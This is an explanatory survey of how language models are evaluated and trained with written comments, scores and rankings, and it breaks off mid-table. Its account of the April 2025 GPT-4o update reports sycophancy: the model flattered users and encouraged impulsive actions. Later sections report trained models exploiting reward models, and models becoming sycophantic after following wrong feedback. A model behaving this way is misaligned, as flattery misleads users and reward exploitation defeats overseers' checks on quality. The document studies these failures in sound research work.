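The ranking can also depend on what people are asked to judge. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) compared 62 systems that turned data about restaurants into sentences. Neural systems generally did well when people judged how natural the sentences sounded, but hand-built systems beat some of them on overall quality.

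With pairwise comparisons, a win rate is enough to compare two models. Leaderboards of many models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

This is the formula that reward models use, with one score per model instead of one per output. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 75 of 100. The odds are 1.5 (60 to 40) for A over B and 3 (75 to 25) for B over C. Under the formula these odds multiply, so the odds of A beating C are 4.5, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. This prediction doesn't require anyone to compare A with C. When there are many models and no set of scores fits all the results exactly, a computer finds the scores that make the observed results most probable.

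The model assumes that a single scale of strength explains every result. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce those preferences. Even so, the method turns thousands of choices into one ranking, and anyone who applies it to the same data gets the same result.

Comments can't be averaged the way scores can. A language model can condense a thousand comments on each model into a paragraph, but someone still has to decide which paragraph describes the worse faults, and two readers could disagree.

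### Why counting complaints misleads

Counting how often people mention a fault looks like a way around the problem. But the share of outputs that draw a complaint, m, depends on two things:

m = f × d

Here f is how often the fault occurs, and d is the chance that an annotator notices and mentions it when it does. Two models with very different faults can have the same m:

| | Outputs with the fault (f) | Chance of a mention (d) | Outputs with a complaint (m) |
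|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Model A has the fault twice as often as model B, but annotators complain about both equally often. If they mentioned only 40% of A's faults, they would complain about 8% of its outputs, and A would look better than B. Collecting more comments would make the complaint rates more precise but would not correct this bias.

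Annotators can easily be more likely to mention a fault in one model's outputs than in another's. One model's mistakes may be harder to notice because its answers are long, or because it writes so fluently that readers trust it. Annotators may also describe only the most important fault in each output, which leaves the others unrecorded. Suppose half of A's outputs that omit something important also contain a false statement, and annotators always write about the false statement. If the developer fixes the false statements, complaints about omissions double from 10% to 20%, although omissions are no more common.

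The simplest remedy is to use comments to find the fault and then ask annotators about it directly. If they answer "Does this summary omit something important?" for every output, they are less likely to overlook the fault, and developers can average their answers.

Another remedy is to have two annotators comment on each output independently. If the first mentions the fault in n₁ outputs, the second in n₂, and both in n₁₂, the estimated number of outputs with the fault is

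n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂.

In 1,000 outputs from model A, each annotator would mention the fault in about 100, and both would mention it in about 50. Multiplying the two annotators' counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 faulty outputs, which matches the true rate of 20%. For model B, both annotators mention the fault in the same 100 outputs, so the estimate is 100. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations in the same way, by catching animals in two rounds. The estimate is too low if both annotators overlook the same subtle cases, which is likely when they have similar training.

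### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, on the strength of good quantitative results and despite a vague verbal warning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The measures in these tests include thumbs up and down, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

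OpenAI also had internal experts talk with each new model before launch, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, even though the company had discussed that risk for a while. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy.

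The company then had to choose between the test results and the testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because users who had tried it responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

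OpenAI suspects that several changes together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One change was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If OpenAI is right, the A/B test was a poor safeguard, because it measured approval partly by the same ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to pass.

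OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process.

In a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest miss was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is fair in hindsight, but the testers' remarks gave OpenAI little to act on. "Slightly off" doesn't identify a fault or show how serious it is, and it is much weaker than a judgment that the old version was better. A comment such as "It agreed with me when I was plainly wrong" would have been much harder to dismiss, and someone could have tested it within hours.

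The case shows that a model can do well in user tests and still have a serious fault, and it suggests that people can sense such a fault before they can name it. But it can't show how often testers' misgivings are right. Companies seldom publish misgivings that proved unfounded, because there was no failure to explain. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and in its account it doesn't say what testers thought of the others.

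That missing information affects how a company should respond to warnings. Suppose 10 of 100 updates are bad, and testers warn about 8 of them. If they also warn about 36 of the 90 good updates, only 8 of their 44 warnings are right, or 18%. If they warn about just 4 good updates, 8 of 12 warnings are right, or 67%. A company should probably delay a launch if 67% of warnings are right, but if only 18% are, it would do better to look for the specific fault before deciding.

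### Describing a difference and then testing it

Researchers have built several systems that describe differences between models in words and then test those descriptions quantitatively. In all of them, language models write the descriptions and do most of the judging. The systems therefore show how to test a claim about how two models differ, but not whether human comments would supply good claims.

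*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes differences between models as "vibes", which are scales such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired outputs and proposes scales. Two other models then judge which output in each pair is further along each scale, scoring the pair 1 or −1, or 0 for a tie. They judge every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer. The system drops a scale if the judges barely agree (a kappa below 0.2) or if it hardly separates the models. It then looks for new scales in the pairs that the remaining scales failed to tell apart.

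Dunlap and colleagues first compared VibeCheck's findings with those of people. In an earlier project, 200 annotators had read answers by humans and by GPT-3.5 and produced ten observations about how the two sets differed. VibeCheck found eight of these, though some matches are loose. For example, the researchers paired "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with an observation that GPT refuses questions outside its knowledge. VibeCheck missed the observation that GPT may make up facts, which for most purposes matters more than any difference in tone. The researchers suspect that the GPT model proposing the scales was poor at spotting GPT's weaknesses.

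VibeCheck also analyzed answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. VibeCheck's scales distinguished Llama 3 70B's answers from those of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time, but predicted which answer people preferred only 61% of the time. A fixed list of ten common differences, written without looking at the answers, identified the models less often (72%) but predicted preferences equally well (61%). Discovering new differences therefore helped tell the models apart but didn't help predict which answer people preferred.

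In two other tests, VibeCheck's scales may have predicted preferences less accurately than always guessing the model that was preferred more often. LLM judges preferred one summarisation model's output 71% of the time, and VibeCheck predicted their choices correctly 61% of the time. On mathematics problems, the judges preferred GPT-4o's solutions 76% of the time, and VibeCheck was right 73% of the time. Always guessing the favourite would have been right 71% and 76% of the time, if the test examples had the same mix of preferences.

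Whether a difference makes a model better can also depend on the task. On Chatbot Arena, the answers people preferred tended to show more humour and emotional expression on writing tasks, but less on questions about science, mathematics and programming. Knowing that model A is funnier therefore doesn't settle which model is better unless the task is specified. Even then, Dunlap and colleagues warn that people may prefer an engaging answer because it is accurate, not because it is engaging, and that running VibeCheck again can produce different scales.

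In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarize each model's strengths and weaknesses on a topic. It read the model's answers to 40 questions, eight at a time, and merged its notes into a card. To test whether the cards were specific, they gave another model two models' cards and answers to a three-question quiz, and asked it to match each card to the right answers. Guessing would succeed half the time. The table compares the cards with two simpler aids: knowing only which model scored higher on the topic overall, and seeing a few sample answers from each.

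| Topic | Report card | Overall score | Sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| High school physics | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Willingness to become less helpful, harmless and honest | 74% | 56% | 90% |

On the school subjects, the cards were at most three percentage points better than the overall score, so a single number could have achieved most of the same result. The cards added much more on the last topic, where the models have no such clear ranking. Sample answers did even better, partly because models use characteristic phrases that identify them. When the researchers removed the style from the quiz answers, matching with samples became much less accurate, and the cards did best.

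Yang and colleagues also came close to ranking models from text alone. An LLM judge read two cards and chose the better model, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Each model starts at 1,200 points, and after each comparison its rating R becomes

R + 32 × (S − E).

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the win probability that the current ratings predict. Beating an equal opponent (E = 0.5) adds 16 points, and beating a much stronger one adds nearly 32. The ratings from cards followed the ratings from actual answers more closely than the models' general Chatbot Arena ratings did, using two comparisons per pair of models instead of 120.

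That is the best evidence here that text can produce a ranking, but the test was easy in one respect. The model writing the cards had the reference answers where they existed, so it could identify wrong answers and write that a low scorer "struggles with combinatorial concepts". The wording therefore partly revealed the scores the judge had to recover. People only rated the cards' quality. Eighteen volunteers gave 230 sets of ratings, which averaged above 4 out of 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity.

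A system that proposes many differences will find some by chance. If two models are identical and a researcher tests 135 supposed differences at the usual 5% level, about seven will pass. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) criticises both VibeCheck and Report Cards for lacking rigorous statistical validation. In its method, one model reads about 20 pairs of outputs and describes a difference. A second model then scores how well new outputs fit that description, seeing them one at a time without being told which model wrote them. A correction for multiple tests keeps the expected share of false claims among those accepted to 5%.

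To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. For every persona, each of the four runs produced at least one accepted description that matched it. That standard is lenient because each run produced up to 35 descriptions, but on average 65% of the sets of prompts yielded a match. The method also confirmed more differences after large changes than after small ones. On one collection of prompts, it confirmed 108 of 135 proposed differences after a model had learned from another model's reasoning, but only 41 after an edit to particular facts.

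Statistical significance still doesn't show how much a difference matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) separates a description's frequency f, the share of output pairs to which it applies, from its accuracy a, the share of those pairs in which it picks the right model. VibeCheck scores each pair as 1, −1 or 0 and takes the average, which equals f × (2a − 1). A rare danger and a tiny difference can therefore get the same score. For a model trained on risky financial advice, a description of its harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of pairs but picked the right model every time, for an average of 0.034. A description that applied to every pair and picked the right model 51.7% of the time would get the same average.

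Some descriptions are easy to confirm without a judge. To check the method's finding that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, Kempf and colleagues counted them. The share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a word counter to test the claim that a model writes shorter recipes in English than in French.

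Checking the differences a method finds doesn't reveal the ones it misses. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume its user was female. Neither of their methods detected this, because the assumption rarely showed in answers to ordinary prompts. Human commenters reading the same answers would probably have missed it too.

These descriptions don't show which model is better. Using more tables, for example, could make a response better or worse. *BehaviorBox* (2025) comes closer by searching for describable kinds of text on which one model outperforms another, but it measures performance by the probabilities that models assign to text, which isn't the same as measuring what readers want.

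### A score with a written reason

Annotators can give both a score and a reason for it. HelpSteer3 does this with the fixed opening sentence of each comment, and Fernandes and colleagues mention a project that collected both scores and comments for a question-answering system. The developer ranks the models by score and reads the reasons to understand the ranking.

Collecting a score with each comment avoids part of the problem with counting complaints, because a fault that the annotator noticed but didn't mention can still lower the score. The comments also help a developer judge whether one model's lead matters. Suppose model A averages 3.9 and model B averages 3.6, and most of B's low scores come with complaints about length. A developer who saw only the averages would reject B, but an instruction to be brief might close the gap.

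An annotator's written reason for a score may not be what led them to it, and asking for a reason may change the score. Someone who has just described a fault in detail may give the output a lower score than someone who only picks a number. Developers should therefore compare scores only between models that annotators judged in the same way.

### Marked errors

Translation researchers have gone further and built the score out of the criticisms. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each error in the text and gives it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Each error then carries a penalty. *Experts, Errors, and Context* uses these:

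| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark, a matter of opinion | 0 |

In an example from a survey by Fernandes and colleagues, a system translates a Portuguese sentence meaning "The best food in the world is Portuguese" as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." "Worst" is a major accuracy error with a penalty of 5, and "are" is a minor fluency error with a penalty of 1, for a total of 6. Correcting only the grammar would leave a penalty of 5, and correcting only the meaning would leave 1. The survey also gives 0.7 as an example of a plain score for the same translation, but that number doesn't show that the translation reverses the original meaning.

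A system's score is its average penalty per segment (usually a sentence), so lower is better. Unlike a count of complaints, this score gives each kind of fault an explicit weight, and a developer who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the scores without having anyone reread the translations. The weights can change which system wins. If one system makes a single major error and another makes seven minor ones, the first has the better score, 5 to 7, when a major error counts as 5. It has the worse score, 10 to 7, when a major error counts as 10, as the MQM standard recommends. The researchers chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems, not because they had found that readers consider a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

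They applied MQM to translations from the 2020 WMT evaluation, with three professionals marking each segment, and had other professionals rate the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows how some ranks changed.

| Translation | WMT rank | Rank by professionals' ratings | MQM rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase (English to German) | 10th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Online-B (English to German) | 5th | 9th | 9th |
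| eTranslation (English to German) | 9th | 7th | 6th |
| Second human translation (Chinese to English) | 9th | 2nd | 2nd |
| DiDi NLP (Chinese to English) | 2nd | 9th | 9th |

In the original evaluation, crowd workers, researchers and some translators rated the translations from 0 to 100. They put one human translation last in each language pair, whereas MQM ranked every human translation above every machine translation. But professionals' simple ratings produced almost the same ranking as MQM. Most of the difference in ranking therefore seems to come from who judged the translations, and a developer who needs only a ranking could ask professionals for simple ratings.

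*Experts, Errors, and Context* argues that MQM is better at separating systems of similar quality, since it put two Chinese-to-English systems further apart than the ratings did. But the two scales differ, so the raw gaps aren't comparable. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap was about 35% under MQM and 29% under the ratings, a small difference. The two formats disagreed more about individual segments, where their rank correlation was only about 0.5.

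The annotations used to rank the systems are more clearly useful for diagnosis, because they show developers what to work on. The English-to-German machine system with the best MQM score was outstanding in accuracy but only average in fluency, while eTranslation was the reverse.

Translators who mark errors still differ in how strict they are. In Chinese to English, the strictest translator's average penalty was 6.27 and the most lenient one's was 3.50. That gap is more than three times the gap between the best and worst machine systems, so a developer who gave each system to a different translator would mostly be comparing translators. The researchers avoided this by having each translator mark all ten versions of a document. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) says that agreement is still better than with plain scores, and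 cites agreement values of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English.

A reliable ranking also takes a lot of marking. *Experts, Errors, and Context* estimates that each system needs about 950 marked segments in English to German and 3,700 in Chinese to English before its rank is likely to match the full results closely.

Some of this detail is unnecessary for ranking. Counting only the major errors gave almost the same order as the full scheme. Since 2024, WMT has used a lighter format called Error Span Annotation, in which annotators mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. This saves effort, but the annotations no longer record what kind of error each one is.

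MQM suits translation because most of the faults are local and translators already agree on what to call them. But every sentence of a sycophantic answer can be accurate and well written, and the fault may become visible only after the model has agreed with everything the user said over ten turns. An annotator would have no single phrase to mark but could describe the problem in one sentence, and a developer could then have people rate both models for sycophancy.

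## Do models learn more from comments than from scores or rankings?

Models can learn from comments, and they seem to do better with both comments and comparisons than with either alone. There is much less evidence that comments teach a model more than scores or rankings would for the same effort. The most favourable results come from comments written by a language model. In the best-known experiment with human comments, a method based on comparisons did better.

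### From a comment to something trainable

A training algorithm can maximise a score directly, but the developer must first convert a comment into a reward, a prompt, or a revised output for the model to imitate. Any conversion can lose information, so an experiment on training with comments also tests the conversion. If the trained model does badly, the comments may have been uninformative, or the conversion may have lost useful information.

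*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of RLHF, gives an example of why comments could be worth the effort. An annotator who rejects a funny story about two people in a particular profession might object to humour in general, to jokes about that profession, or to putting individuals in funny stories. A comment would identify the objection, but this helps only if the training method can use comments.

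### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer and colleagues convert comments into revised outputs. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), has five steps:

1. A language model writes a first output x₀ for an input c, such as a Reddit post.
2. A person writes a comment f on x₀.
3. A model reads c, x₀ and f and writes several refinements (five in the main experiment).
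4. A model answers yes or no to questions such as whether a refinement incorporates the comment. The developer keeps the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes".
5. The developer fine-tunes a model to write the chosen refinement, x₁*, when it sees only the input c.

The developer can then collect comments on the new model's outputs and repeat the process. In the running example, one refinement of "AI can change industries" might add "but raises ethical concerns" and another might only change a few words. Step 4 should pick the one that mentions ethics. In step 5, the model learns to write that summary directly from the article.

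The method has much the same aim as RLHF, which is to make good outputs likely. Let R(x₁ | c) be the quality of an output. An ideal model would write each output with a probability p* that rises with its quality:

p*(x₁ | c) ∝ exp(β R(x₁ | c))

The larger β is, the more the ideal model concentrates on the best outputs. To bring the trained model π_θ as close as possible to this ideal, the developer maximises

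E_c Σ p*(x₁ | c) log π_θ(x₁ | c),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Nobody can draw samples from p*, so Scheurer and colleagues draw them from q, the distribution of refinements that steps 1 to 3 produce, and weight each sample by p*/q. They can't calculate q either, and they treat it as constant on the grounds that good comments make all the refinements about equally good. Finally, they let β grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the best refinement. The objective is then ordinary fine-tuning:

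maximise E_c log π_θ(x₁* | c)

The comment no longer appears in this formula. It affects training only through the refinements and the choice between them, so any part that the refining model does not use is lost. In practice, R is also the probability of "yes" in step 4. This probability measures whether a refinement follows the comment, so it is a good substitute for quality only if the comment is right.

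### Results on summaries

A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions wrote the original summaries and the refinements. The researchers then fine-tuned the plain version of GPT-3, since OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for the instruction-trained one. People ranked the resulting summaries of 698 new posts against human-written summaries.

A model fine-tuned on 5,000 refinements had a win rate of 31.3% against the human summaries. Fine-tuning on 5,000 human-written summaries gave 28.9%, and the model that wrote the original summaries scored 22.5%. The 2.4-point difference between the two fine-tuned models could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. Even a tie would be surprising, because the human summaries were better than the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier for a model to imitate, and GPT-3 did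 assign higher probability to the refinements than to the human summaries.

Part of ILF's 8.8-point gain in win rate over the original model did not come from comments. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the original model's summaries, without any human feedback, gave a win rate of 27.3%, which accounts for 4.8 of those points.

In a second evaluation, people ranked a different set of summaries, including some from a method that combined comments with comparisons. The researchers had trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries of each post.

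| Method | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 35.4% |
| ILF | 36.0% |
| Original model, best of 64 | 45.1% |
| ILF, then best of 64 | 50.8% |

Comparisons therefore did better than comments by 9 points. Chaudhari and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that comments are more effective than comparisons for summarisation, but it supports only the weaker claim that the two work well together.

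The formats also weren't compared on equal terms. Picking the best of 64 requires 64 summaries for every post, even after training, whereas ILF's model writes one. On the other hand, the researchers collected equal numbers of comments and comparisons, although comments take longer. At the speeds they measured, people could make nearly 15,000 comparisons in the time it takes to write 5,000 comments. The additional comparisons would probably have helped, since the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 53.4% after 100 comparisons to 67.2% after 1,000 and 73.4% after 5,000.

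The combined method's lead of 5.7 points over comparisons alone is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. But the comments may not have caused all of it. Fine-tuning on the original summaries had already produced a gain of nearly 5 points for single summaries. The researchers didn't test that model with the best-of-64 method, so it is hard to say how much the comments added.

An earlier result made comments look far more efficient. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on summaries refined using only 100 comments, which they wrote themselves, and it reached a win rate of 51.0% against human summaries. But those human summaries were written by Reddit users about their own posts, and people preferred the later project's human summaries to such summaries 72.0% of the time. Fine-tuning on the original, unrefined summaries also did well, at 44.0%, and with only 100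 test posts the standard error was 5 points. When the researchers repeated the method in 2023 with 100 comments from crowd workers, the resulting model did worse than the one that wrote the original summaries.

### How much the comment contributes

A model can often improve a text without being told what is wrong with it. To measure how much the comments themselves helped, Scheurer and colleagues also asked the model to improve its summaries without any comments. Evaluators compared each refinement with the original summary, and crowd workers judged whether the refinement addressed the comment's main point.

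| Refinement | Preferred to the original | Dealt with the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Without a comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With a comment, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With a comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

If refinements were no better than the originals, people would prefer them 50% of the time. Asking for an improvement raised that rate by 9.4 points. Including the comment raised it by only another 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance, and choosing the best refinement raised it by a further 5.2. The comment helped with that choice, but comparisons may have helped more. A refinement chosen by the reward model trained on comparisons beat a randomly chosen one 63.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for one chosen by a model that read the comment.

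The comment had a clearer effect on content, raising the share of refinements that dealt with its main point from 30.8% to 49.6%, a rise too large to be chance. The 30.8% without a comment is already high, probably because most complaints were about omissions, and a more detailed summary will often happen to include the missing point.

The model's refinements dealt with the main point of the comment about half the time, and the best of five did so 57.4% of the time. These are respectable results, because the new summaries that people wrote dealt with the main point only 74.0% of the time. The same annotator wrote the comment and the new summary, so forgetting or misunderstanding the complaint can't explain much of the human shortfall. The 48-token limit on summaries may have left too little room.

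### Comments for updating a reward model

Comments can also improve the reward model. Ye and Benton, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider tasks where an expert can judge outputs well but has time for only a small share of them. A cheap reward model does the rest. The risk is over-optimisation, in which the trained model finds outputs that the reward model scores highly and the expert doesn't. Their method is a loop:

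1. Train the model by reinforcement learning against the reward model.
2. Stop when the expert's scores begin to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Have the expert comment on and score a fresh set of outputs.
4. Use the comments to update the reward model, then resume training.

The test used two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI safety research project. The "expert" was a stronger language model in both cases, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and then gave the output a score from 0 to 100.

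Ye and Benton measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S_trained − S_start) / (S_max − S_start)

S is the expert's average score. For S_max, they trained the model on the expert's scores without a reward model. This took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs and raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. A method that raised the story score by 31 points would have a PGR of 31/39, or about 80%.

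| Use of the expert's comments | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None; the expert only decides when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| In the reward model's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the reward model, smaller samples | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the reward model, larger samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

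Prompts took few resources but were of limited use. The best ones contained a rubric that the expert model wrote after studying ten graded outputs. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than leaving the reward model unchanged. In both tasks, later rounds of comments hardly helped, and the expert spent most of its effort checking for over-optimisation and choosing between prompts.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The reward model learned to reproduce both the expert's critique and score, but it needed thousands of examples. In story writing, training on a small number of examples at first made its scores agree less with the expert's. The run that recovered 80% of the gap used roughly 7,500 assessments, judging by the stated saving. A human who spent seven minutes on each story, including four minutes of reading, would need about 875 hours to produce that many.

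The savings in the table also overstate what comments contribute, because they are measured against direct training on the expert's scores. Any reward model reduces the number of expert judgements needed, even one that learns from scores alone. A more informative test used a reward model for stories trained on as many assessments as the largest run, but on only the scores. The model being trained began to exploit this reward model within 200 steps of every update. With full critiques, training could run for 800 steps between updates and recover the whole gap.

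Leaving out the scores, by contrast, did no harm. In another run, the researchers showed the reward model only the expert's comments, had it use them to write its own assessments, and trained it on those assessments. It recovered about 80% of the gap, as did a reward model that had also seen the scores.

Ye and Benton's result is the strongest evidence that comments can teach a model more than scores, but their reward models differed in more than the feedback they learned from. The one that learned from critiques wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, whereas the one that learned from scores gave a number immediately. Writing out the reasoning might itself make a reward model harder to exploit. A fairer comparison would let both models reason first. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

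Their analysis suggests how a reward model fails. Let A be the reward model's score for an output minus its average score for outputs on the same prompt, and let R be the expert's score. A small training step changes the expert's average score by about

ΔJ ≈ η E[R × A],

where η is the size of the step. Training therefore helps as long as the outputs that the reward model puts above average are also the ones the expert prefers. In the run without comments, each update restored this agreement, but it collapsed again within a few hundred steps. The formula is a rough guide at best, and it often predicted a rise when the expert's score was actually falling.

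It also mattered which model the comments were about. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the beginning, the reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap for stories. The first-round reward model didn't, having learned only from comments on the untrained model's stories. Training presumably produces new faults that the expert couldn't have commented on earlier. In the experiments with prompts, sending the expert random outputs worked as well as choosing those on which the reward model was inconsistent or disagreed most with the expert.

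All these results depend on using Claude Opus as a stand-in for a human expert. A language model's critiques are long, orderly and easy for another language model to imitate, while the crowd workers' comments on summaries were short and varied. Claude Opus also supplied the final scores, so a PGR of 100% means that its ratings of the outputs reached the highest level expected from training. It doesn't show that readers liked the stories or that the research plans would work.

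### Keeping, scoring or compressing the comment

Other training methods differ mainly in how much of the comment they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges them from those that keep the full text to those that reduce it to a single preference. The survey uses "verbal feedback" broadly enough to include pairwise comparisons. One of its leading examples of success is a 1.3-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after training on people's rankings. This result supports training on rankings but doesn't show that comments would have done better.

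ILF removes the comment before fine-tuning, but ALT, a method from 2024, leaves it in the training text. The model can then learn how a particular comment should change an answer, as well as what a better answer looks like. Keeping the comment doesn't guarantee a better result, however. Scheurer and colleagues also trained a model to write a comment on a summary and then a refined summary. Its win rate against human summaries was 26.1%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary ILF, perhaps because learning both tasks was too hard.

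Another approach turns the comment into rewards for particular words or passages. If a comment points out a wrong date, the reward model can penalise only the date. The survey by Tayal and colleagues reports that scoring each reasoning step works substantially better than scoring only the final answer, which fits the theory that much of a comment's value lies in locating the fault. But this approach is harder to apply to omissions, which made up most of the complaints about Reddit summaries. No word in "AI can change industries" is wrong, so there is nothing specific to penalise.

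Reducing a comment to a preference loses the most information. For example, "A is better than B because it handles the unusual case" becomes "A is better than B". Tayal and colleagues think that loss is increasingly justified because preferences are easy to collect from language models. They also note that nobody has established in general when comments are worth their extra cost. Xu and colleagues' theory partly answers this question, but only for a learner that can interpret the comments reliably.

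Recent methods also combine comments with scores in reinforcement learning. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses comments where scores alone fail. In this type of training, a model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If all the answers in a group of eight get a reward of 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

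The GOLF method gives the model all its failed answers to a prompt, with a critique of each, and has it make new attempts. If one succeeds, it replaces a failed answer in the group, so the model has a correct answer to imitate. In a group of eight, the average reward becomes 1/8, which gives the successful answer an advantage of 7/8 and each failed one −1/8. The model also practises writing refinements during the same training.

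The table shows average scores over six measures of general chat and writing ability, for two small models.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| The same, plus critiques of single answers | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Critiques of single answers added 1 point for Llama and nothing for Qwen. The larger gain came when the model was given several failed answers together and also trained to refine them. Almost half of GOLF's lead over the other critique method on Llama comes from one of the six measures, so the smaller gain on Qwen may be more typical.

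Huang and colleagues report that training on scores alone took about 2.2 times as many steps as GOLF to reach the same performance. But GOLF also generates and scores a second group of answers for each prompt, so it must reduce computation by much less than that. A language model wrote all the critiques, and another model judged the results.

### Correct comments that models don't use

A comment helps only if the model acts on it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses newer models to repeat the test of refinements with and without a comment. The researchers asked a large and a small model to improve 1,000 naturalistic examples and 2,000 synthetic ones. They made the synthetic examples by introducing four kinds of fault into responses to 500 difficult prompts. The last column of the table gives the share of the remaining problems that the comment helped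 to solve, assuming that a comment never makes a response worse.

| Refining model | Solved without a comment | Solved with a comment | Share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 version, Reddit summaries (2023) | 31% | 50% | 27% |
| Small model, naturalistic examples (2026) | 26% | 53% | 36% |
| Large model, naturalistic examples (2026) | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Small model, synthetic examples (2026) | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
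| Large model, synthetic examples (2026) | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |

On the naturalistic examples, comments raised the small model's success rate by 27 points and the large model's by 19. But the large model had fewer problems left to solve, and comments helped it with a much larger share of them. On the synthetic examples, where both models solved more problems, the two shares were much closer. These results suggest that better models need comments less often and use them at least as well when they do. The first row is only a rough comparison because the summaries were a different task.

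Even with the comment, the large model failed to solve 11% of the naturalistic problems. *Feedback Friction* (2025) investigates why models fail to use feedback from another model. The researchers rule out several plausible causes, including the model's confidence in its first answer, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how they sampled new answers produced only modest improvements. They have no definite explanation and suggest training models to be more receptive to feedback.

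### Wrong comments that models follow

Making a model more receptive to comments has a drawback, because some comments are wrong. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with the full comment in view may learn to follow criticism indiscriminately. They cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) as evidence that incorrect feedback, even when well-meant, makes models sycophantic.

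How receptive a model should be to comments depends on how accurate they are. Suppose a cautious model follows 60% of correct comments and 10% of wrong ones, while a receptive model follows 95% of correct comments and 90% of wrong ones. Each correct comment that a model follows removes an error, and each wrong one it follows adds an error.

| Correct comments out of 100 | Cautious model: errors removed minus added | Receptive model: errors removed minus added |
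|---|---|---|
| 90 | 54 − 1 = 53 | 85.5 − 9 = 76.5 |
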